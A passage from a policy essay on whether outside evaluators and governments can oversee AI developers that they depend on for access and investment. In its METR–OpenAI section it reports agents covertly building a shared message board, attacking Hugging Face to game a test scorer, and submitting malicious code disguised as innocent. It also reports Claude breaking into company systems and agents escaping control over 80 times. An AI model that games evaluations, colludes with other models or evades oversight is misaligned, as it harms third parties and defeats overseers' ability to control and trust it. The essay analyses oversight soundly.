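Staff also move between developers and evaluators. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had also worked at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American body that became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. Nobody has shown that such a move changed an evaluator's findings, and evaluators would know much less without people who had built these systems.

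Developers usually pay more than the public bodies that evaluate them. In 2025 the UK institute advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000, while Anthropic's advertised salaries for research engineers started above $300,000, excluding shares. In 2024 the EU AI Office recruited technology specialists on contracts starting at roughly €4,000 a month. An official on that salary who writes a harsh report about a developer may later want a job there.

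### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic regularly publishes its own assessment of whether its models could cause a catastrophe. Part of its August 2026 *Risk Report* covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at causing harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage if a model did misbehave.

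Three METR staff assessed this argument in October. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They describe the review as relatively lightweight. For its 2025 review of an earlier report on sabotage by Claude, METR says it also obtained further non-public evidence from Anthropic in writing and in conversation.

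METR's best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had claimed. It believed this mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Relying on the models' limited capability is worrying, because that reason for thinking them safe gets weaker as they become more capable.

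Anthropic had left some examples out of the public report, and those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too reassured, and could not have discovered this without METR.

But METR had no power to make Anthropic improve the monitoring or delay the next model. The review appeared on 20 October and covered models that Anthropic already had in July, so no release depended on it. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

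METR could still hope to embarrass Anthropic into doing better, which had worked to some extent before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the previous risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the argument inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a key field. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and prepared a second review to match the revision. The updated document, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, shows that METR had also used five passages missing from the public version and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

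A company loses little by correcting a document. But if METR had concluded that Anthropic should stop using a model, METR would have needed a regulator, a director or Anthropic's own staff to act on that conclusion.

### More access, but less to publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The company had also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

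Anthropic's announcement lists independence among the things a good evaluator needs, by which it means holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR holds no shares in Anthropic and is mostly financially independent of it. But it is hard to see how any evaluator could be operationally independent while its work requires access that the company grants.

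The comparison with banks also makes METR's position look stronger than it is, as Gyges points out. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, because the law requires supervision, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it is willing to accept the criticism.

The new access produced better information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on the private report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but it thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

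*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and judged that the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The public sentence was therefore defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to two.

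METR published a second document that day on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It also published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

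Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. This is a respectable reason, since a faster race is one of METR's concerns. But the redactions also withhold the evidence outsiders would need to judge whether METR's conclusions were too lenient or too harsh. Outside review would be especially valuable here because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material.

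Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had described this danger in September while writing in a personal capacity. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science is too young for evaluators to certify anybody as safe, and that they should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can tell the rigorous evaluators from the friendly ones. Cotra accepts that some redactions will always be needed to protect trade secrets. The November assessment shows how extensive those redactions can be when the most informative evidence is also the most commercially sensitive.

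### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had built a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

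OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and METR spent nearly all its effort on the last week of that period. METR had seven agreed questions to answer. The scope excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. Greenblatt (2026), in a post about the same work, notes that the agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards. METR could therefore study why the agents attacked but not why OpenAI had failed to stop them, which an overseer would usually want to know first.

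Within those limits, OpenAI was fairly generous. It had planned a two-day visit, but when METR said its data was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied more. The extra time let METR correct at least one mistake. METR had thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages was a stage in a project, but learned on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had been directing hundreds of others.

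METR received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, but it could not query the model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes this model as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. There is an obvious safety reason for restricting access to such a model, but the restriction also prevented METR from rerunning the events with one detail changed, which is the normal way to find out what caused them.

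Commenters on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, pointed out that METR also depended on AI for its analysis. METR had too many transcripts to read, so it delegated much of the work to AI, mostly to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the incident. In one case an agent had submitted malicious code with an innocent-looking description, and the AI summary of the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR caught the omission and saw no sign that it was deliberate, but it would have been harder to catch if the models had been covering for each other.

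OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's text. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public report. METR paraphrased other passages and marked where it had done so. It also published the terms of the engagement, which OpenAI had agreed to at the start. Critics who object to the terms know about them because METR published them.

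Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as METR's independent 91-page report. METR had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and had no mandate to check it. Readers could easily have assumed that METR had vouched for it.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious safety incidents to the state, and send it summaries of the risks they see in using models internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers. When developers release a new model, they have to say how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing it, but they could comply by saying that none were. An earlier draft of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030,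 but legislators removed that requirement before it passed.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for the companies it covers. These companies also write the frameworks they have to follow. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, criticizes Anthropic's compliance framework for containing no binding commitments about internal use of its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays this criticism and Amodei's reply that the company needs flexibility. A draft federal bill that leaked from Anthropic would override much state law, and Mowshowitz doubts that it would be better than no bill.

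New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Like California's law, it gives evaluators no right to enter a company or test a model.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model for documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

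The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, and there seems to be no public case of it using them to compel access to a model. The Act applies to models that a company places on the European market, and the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack was for OpenAI's internal use, so the Commission might well have had no right to test it.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, which most large developers have signed, asks them to bring in qualified outside evaluators for their riskiest models. It makes an exception for developers that search early enough and find none. METR has only a few dozen people, and similar organisations have not many more, so that exception could matter a good deal.

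Ordinary lawsuits may be more useful than any of these laws for obtaining records. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can ask the court to order disclosure of the safeguard records that METR had agreed not to examine. Getting them this way would take years, whereas METR published its findings within seven weeks of the attack.

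### Does revocable access make evaluators gentler?

Speed and candour are both arguments for keeping access voluntary. Companies that face a legal demand tend to send it to their lawyers, who hand over only what it covers. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, answered questions and collected new data during the busiest weeks of their own investigation. Voluntary cooperation can also turn up things that nobody thought to ask for. In August 2026, while Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a batch that its own search had missed, which contained a fourth case of Claude breaking into a real company's systems.

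An evaluator that can lose its access has a reason to soften its reports. Suppose a blunt report would prevent harm worth 10 but carries a 20 per cent chance that developers stop cooperating, a loss of 40 on the same scale. Its expected gain is 2. A gentler report that prevents harm worth 8 and carries a 5 per cent chance of losing access has an expected gain of 6. Even an evaluator that cares only about the public would choose the gentler report, and readers would not learn what the blunt one would have said.

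METR came close to describing this calculation in a footnote to the OpenAI report. It said that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it had been conscious that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. It wrote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive claims, and it disclosed much more than most auditors would volunteer. But it was still saying that fear of losing access affected what it published, even though OpenAI had apparently made no threats.

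Other documented instances are very hard to find. No developer is publicly known to have cut off an evaluator because of a critical report, and most of the public evidence suggests the opposite. METR said publicly in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and Anthropic responded by giving it more access. The UK institute depends on Anthropic's goodwill, but it published what Mythos 5 had done to real people during its tests, even though this also revealed the institute's own decision to leave internet access on. Anthropic then published an investigation of the incident.

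Developers have also made it harder for themselves to end the arrangement. After Amodei's promise and the White House accord, expelling METR would be front-page news, so W is higher than it was a year ago. But a company could punish an evaluator without expelling it. It could offer two days instead of six, or leave an awkward question out of the scope, and say its staff were busy.

Contracts have varied widely in how much control they give developers over what evaluators publish. In the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of which had a right to approve the public report. METR nonetheless cautioned that it had not designed the exercise to hold companies robustly to account. By October it was reviewing Anthropic's risk report under a contract that let the company veto the entire review. Anthropic never used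 the veto, but METR's staff knew about it while writing.

Few cases are known, which may mean that evaluators rarely hold back criticism, or only that doing so leaves little evidence. Early drafts would help to show which explanation is right. METR gave OpenAI at least two private reports before it published the third, and comparing all three would show which criticisms became milder and whether OpenAI had asked for the changes.

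## Governments that rely on AI developers for growth and defence

Legal powers over AI developers matter only if governments are willing to use them. Many governments want the investment that AI brings, and their armed forces and intelligence agencies increasingly use the developers' models. If Lindblom is right about investment, this reliance would be enough to make officials avoid strict rules, even if no developer threatened them.

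### What AI adds to the US economy

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together they plan to spend as much as $740 billion, much of it on AI data centres, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. The 2026 total equals more than 2 per cent of US GDP (roughly $32 trillion), though the companies will spend some of it abroad.

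Numbers like these have encouraged a belief that AI is holding up the American economy. An essay published by the IMF (2026) describes AI-related investment as "a large share of GDP growth". The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 per cent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of GDP growth (Fortune, 2025).

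Furman's more recent estimate is much smaller. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), he puts the effect of building data centres at about 0.3 per cent of GDP so far (roughly $100 billion), or 0.6 per cent (roughly $190 billion) with the stock market gains that came with it.

The 92 per cent is a share of growth over six slow months for the economy, while the 0.3 per cent is an addition to the size of the whole economy. The 92 per cent figure also ignores imports. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and $7 billion of that goes on imported chips and machinery, investment rises by $10 billion but GDP by only $3 billion, because GDP counts what a country produces. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) make the same point about the first three quarters of 2025, when AI spending gave demand an outsized boost but added less to growth.

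Some of the growth would have happened without AI. Furman said in 2025 that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower without the boom, and that other industries might then have supplied about half as much growth as AI did.

The economist Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute explains that the stock market matters because people tend to spend more when their shares rise. Productivity has contributed little so far. Furman calls the signs of gains from AI "debatable and not large". *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Federal Reserve measure of productivity that excludes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. That measure grew by only 0.07 per cent in the year to early 2026.

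A government that regulates would risk losing only part of the boom. If a safety law reduced the boom by a tenth, the cost on Furman's figures would be about 0.06 per cent of GDP, or $19 billion. A rich country could afford that to prevent a serious harm.

But L in the bargaining model is what officials believe they would lose. They may be thinking of the 92 per cent figure, or fear that a strict law would crash share prices and do more damage than a gradual slowdown. They may also be counting on growth in the 2030s that nobody can measure yet. Furman's estimate is therefore a good argument against holding back from regulation, but weak evidence that governments aren't doing so.

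### HSBC and "too big to jail"

American prosecutors have faced a similar choice over large banks. In December 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted to breaking US money-laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay about $1.92 billion. Drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through its American subsidiary. HSBC had also processed about $660 million in payments prohibited by sanctions, in some cases after deleting the names of countries such as Iran.

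The Justice Department chose a *deferred prosecution agreement* instead of demanding a guilty plea. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company keeps to agreed conditions, in this case for five years.

In March 2013 the attorney general, Eric Holder, told a Senate committee that some banks had become so large that it was "difficult for us to prosecute them", because charges might harm the national or even the world economy. Two months later he said that people had misconstrued his remark and that banks were "not too big to jail".

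*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, uses internal Treasury emails to reconstruct the decision on whether to prosecute HSBC. By early September 2012, the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended seeking a guilty plea. British regulators learned of this on a conference call on 4 September. Six days later George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve, with a copy to the Treasury secretary, warning that prosecuting a bank as important as HSBC could cause financial contagion.

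On 11 September the American regulator that charters national banks said it could not rule out a hearing on whether to revoke HSBC's charter if the bank pleaded guilty. British officials replied that even the threat of revocation could cause "a global financial disaster". The prosecutors reported that their leaders wanted to understand the "collateral consequences" before deciding. On 7 November Holder offered HSBC the deferred agreement, supposedly as a final offer with a week to accept. The bank negotiated for another month and won several changes.

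Republican staff wrote this account of a Democratic administration. The committee never formally adopted it, although Gulf News' *Some banks are too big even for US Justice Department* notes that no member dissented. The Justice Department withheld its own records, so the staff inferred the department's motives from what Treasury officials wrote. Still, those officials were writing at the time and had no obvious reason to invent the prosecutors' worries, and their account matches what Holder first told the Senate.

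Holder later gave a different reason for the lack of cases against bank executives after the financial crisis, blaming "statutory and sometimes factual inabilities" to bring them (The Intercept, 2016). Weak evidence may well have protected individuals, but it is a poor explanation for sparing HSBC itself, which admitted the facts. As early as 1999, Holder had advised prosecutors to consider the economic damage from convicting a large company, so he may have been applying a long-held principle and not simply giving way to Britain.

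HSBC did not need to threaten to withhold anything, because losing its charter would have stopped its dollar payments whether it wanted that or not. The warnings came mainly from Britain, which had its own reasons to protect one of its largest banks.

Nobody seems to have worked out how large the loss would be. The Justice Department asked the Treasury, which replied that it could not meaningfully assess it. In 2014 Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas both pleaded guilty to American charges, after prosecutors checked with regulators that the banks could keep operating, and no crisis followed. HSBC was more important to the financial system than either bank, but the comparison suggests that better preparation could have made a guilty plea by HSBC much safer.

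A government has more time to prepare for losing AI investment than for a bank failure, because a bank can fail in a day, while a company that dislikes a new law usually takes years to build its data centres elsewhere.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for other customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

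The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what happened next, largely from facts that neither side disputed. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

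The government openly threatened Anthropic on 24 February 2026, when the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave it three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to comply.

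Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

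The department had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | First designation | Second designation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement provision | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Blocked on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
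| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September, by two votes to one |

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) concerns the second designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the April order that left that designation in force. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness".

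In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair process. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo, completed after Trump and Hegseth had announced the measures. In it, the government warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the defence department has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Lin concluded that the only remaining argument was that officials could not trust Anthropic, a claim based largely on what the company had told the press.

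The appeals court in Washington took the danger more seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

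The two courts were partly discussing different risks. A developer that cannot change a model after delivery could still have trained it beforehand to refuse certain tasks. Lin noted that the department and its cloud providers test each model before using it, but METR's experience suggests that such tests can miss a lot. Katsas's worry therefore has some basis, but it applies to every developer, and the department singled out the one that had argued with it in public.

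Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The case was still open in November, as Krumins and Ligon (2026) note in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

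### How hard was Claude to replace?

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic conflicting accounts of how much the department needed Claude. He said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the department "had many other vendors to choose from". He then raised the Defense Production Act, which would make little sense for a product he could easily buy elsewhere.

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The government's personnel office blocked it at once, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

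The military needed longer to remove Anthropic's products, and its chief information officer allowed 180 days. Trump warned the company to "be helpful during this phase out period" or face civil and criminal consequences. The White House evidently thought a sudden withdrawal would hurt, though Anthropic had never threatened one.

The newest model was the hardest to do without. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, and offered it to government partners. According to press reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using it. That month, senior White House officials also met Amodei to discuss working together. A government would not normally want cybersecurity help from a company it regards as a saboteur.

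In the bargaining model, the department's L was fairly small for the older Claude models, because rivals could supply something similar and Anthropic was willing to help the department switch. It was probably larger for Mythos, which may explain why officials kept talking to the company.

The government could do Anthropic far more damage than the loss of a $200 million agreement. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with worries. The measures also hurt the government's other suppliers, whose trade associations told the court about terminated contracts and disrupted workflows. The department chose a punishment that other developers were bound to notice, even though it could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement, as the law blog Notice & Comment points out.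 Lin emphasised that the department had always been free to choose another AI supplier.

### Was this oversight at all?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. On this view, the government was overseeing a supplier that had become too powerful. Thayer (2026) defends the department on these grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, arguing that a "mission-critical" AI supplier creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. The argument has some force, since few people would want a company to decide during a war which lawful operations it approves of.

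Others see Anthropic as the overseer, since its two restrictions were meant to limit what the government did with AI. On this view, the government was the overseen party, and the resource it controlled was the business it took away from Anthropic. But nobody had appointed Anthropic to check the military, and it could not enforce the restrictions or see whether the department obeyed them.

Put most simply, this was a dispute between a supplier and a customer that also had the powers of a state. It shows that the US government is willing to harm a leading developer, which is evidence against the idea that dependence has made the government timid. It is weaker evidence about the government's willingness to impose safety rules, because the department wanted fewer restrictions on AI.

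Punishing one company is also easier than regulating all of them. When the department dropped Anthropic, it could turn to OpenAI. If a strict law led every developer to leave, the government would have no American alternative. But the developers' threat to leave would be less credible, because each would gain customers by staying while its rivals left.

### Retreats in Brussels, London and Washington

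The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or assessing borrowers. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices a year later. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, postponed the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

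The postponed duties fall largely on companies that build or use AI for particular purposes, many of them European, so fear of losing the big AI developers does not explain this delay well. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which matter most to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, began on time. The same amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people.

Poor preparation is a better explanation than American pressure. Companies were supposed to demonstrate compliance by following technical standards, but the bodies writing those standards were well behind schedule. Lobbying probably contributed too. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. If the EU had mainly been giving way to President Trump, who threatened tariffs that summer against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies, it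 would surely have started with the rules for American developers.

Britain fits the dependence explanation better. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised to place requirements on companies developing the most powerful AI models. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had planned a short bill to make developers hand over models for testing by what is now the AI Security Institute, but had delayed it. Unnamed Labour sources told the paper that ministers wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration and worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In September 2025 American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain, including £22 billion from Microsoft.

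This bill was aimed at the companies whose investment Britain wanted, and the institute still has to ask developers for access. The evidence is only second-hand, though. In June 2025 ministers also said they now wanted a broader bill covering copyright, which they had just fought over at length with the House of Lords. They may also have been more afraid of Washington, with which they were negotiating over tariffs, than of any developer. Internal papers from late 2024 could show which concern came first.

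The United States began to retreat from AI oversight before the AI boom was large enough to explain it. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump did so on his first day back in office. Party and ideology are enough to explain that decision.

In early November 2026, Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. His opposition matters more now that the Supreme Court has let presidents dismiss most agency heads at will, because he could fire a regulator who wanted stricter rules.

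Competition with China is largely part of the dependence explanation, because a government that thinks it is in an arms race needs its developers more, which raises L. But the administration has not always put the race first. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful AI chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with the view that even modest safety rules would reduce America's lead too much.

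In 2025 AI investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also backed a political group with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws, especially those passed by states. If Hacker and Pierson are right that businesses lobby openly once they can no longer count on officials' fear of losing investment, this spending suggests that developers do not feel safe from regulation.

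Neither Trump's ideology nor the AI industry's money persuaded Congress to block state AI laws in 2025. In July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) describes a letter in which 36 state attorneys general opposed a similar proposal for that year's defence bill. Congress left the proposal out, and Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

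### California sues OpenAI

California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so if dependence on AI developers makes governments reluctant to regulate them, California should be among the most reluctant. In 2024 it did hold back. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety measures for the largest models and let the attorney general sue over serious harm. OpenAI wrote to the bill's sponsor that the law would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. This was closer to a prediction than a threat, but it still raised the prospect of California losing AI business. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His message mentioned that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size rather than by how people used them.

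On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses the company of ignoring warning signs, failing to monitor its experiments and misleading the public about safety. It says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, but publicly disclosed only 27 cases. OpenAI had said in August that it was isolating its tests better and adding monitoring, and that the incident had not affected its customers' data.

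Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from breaking the law. He is also asking for $2,500 per violation from both defendants, OpenAI's charitable foundation and its business, each. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, but it could reach billions of dollars if the court counted every person misled by a safety claim.

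Bonta sued OpenAI even though his 2025 agreement with the company was meant to keep its headquarters in California. The agreement put OpenAI's contribution at more than $1 billion a year, about 0.025 per cent of a state economy of over $4 trillion. He is also asking for much less than closure, and improving its testing would cost OpenAI far less than leaving the state.

Other states are a useful comparison because they have fewer AI jobs to lose. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly done to its users. Fifteen states asked OpenAI for answers about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued later than Florida but went further over the attack than the coalition did, so its dependence on OpenAI does not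 seem to have softened its response much. California's lawsuit is weaker evidence about legislation, where Newsom had to consider the whole industry and not just one company accused of breaking existing law.

California's more serious dependence may be on OpenAI's records. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The state alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. But California can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce its files, an option WADA lacked when Russia sealed the Moscow laboratory.

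## Arrangements that keep an overseer able to act

Several arrangements let an overseer act without the overseen party's goodwill. A court order can secure a company's files, and other arrangements can secure a service or budget the overseer depends on, or a penalty it can use without serious harm to itself. In the bargaining model, these arrangements work by raising G (the harm prevented) or W (the party's loss from withholding), or by lowering S (the party's loss from the sanction), L (the overseer's loss from withholding) or q (the chance of withholding).

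### Replacing failed energy suppliers

Between July 2021 and May 2022, 29 British energy suppliers failed. Many failed because the wholesale price of gas rose nearly sixfold between February and December 2021, while a price cap limited what they could charge. Their customers' gas and electricity kept flowing because the suppliers owned no pipes or cables. They bought energy wholesale and sold it on, so a rival could take on their customers by taking over the billing.

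Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, moved nearly 2.4 million customers of failed suppliers to other companies under its *supplier of last resort* procedure. *The energy supplier market*, a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, puts the cost at £2.7 billion, or about £94 per customer when spread across all energy bills. That is more than £1,100 for each customer moved, although the total also includes payments the failed suppliers had missed under renewable energy schemes.

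The procedure lowers L because Ofgem can let a small supplier fail, or withdraw its licence, without customers losing their heating. The public still loses money, and the cost was large partly because Ofgem had set what it called a "low bar" for new suppliers and had not looked closely at their finances. It did so to encourage competition, but knowing that it could replace any small supplier may also have made it less careful.

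Bulb Energy had about 1.5 million customers, and officials doubted that rivals could absorb more than a million households at once, so Bulb went into special administration. Between 2018 and 2020, the energy department, the Treasury and Ofgem had rehearsed the failure of a large supplier and written a handbook with templates for the court application and funding agreement. Bulb told the government on 20 November 2021 that it could not pay its debts, and administrators were running it four days later. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023) found that Bulb maintained normal service levels throughout.

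The administrators still needed people and companies that were free to leave. Macquarie, which supplied Bulb's energy, had agreed prices in advance that would save Bulb about £230 million in November and December. It warned that it would have to cancel those contracts if Bulb entered administration, then agreed to keep them in return for a £510 million letter of credit from the UK government. Most of Bulb's staff stayed (the government counted 650 employees when it approved the sale), though officials later worried that resignations might disrupt the service.

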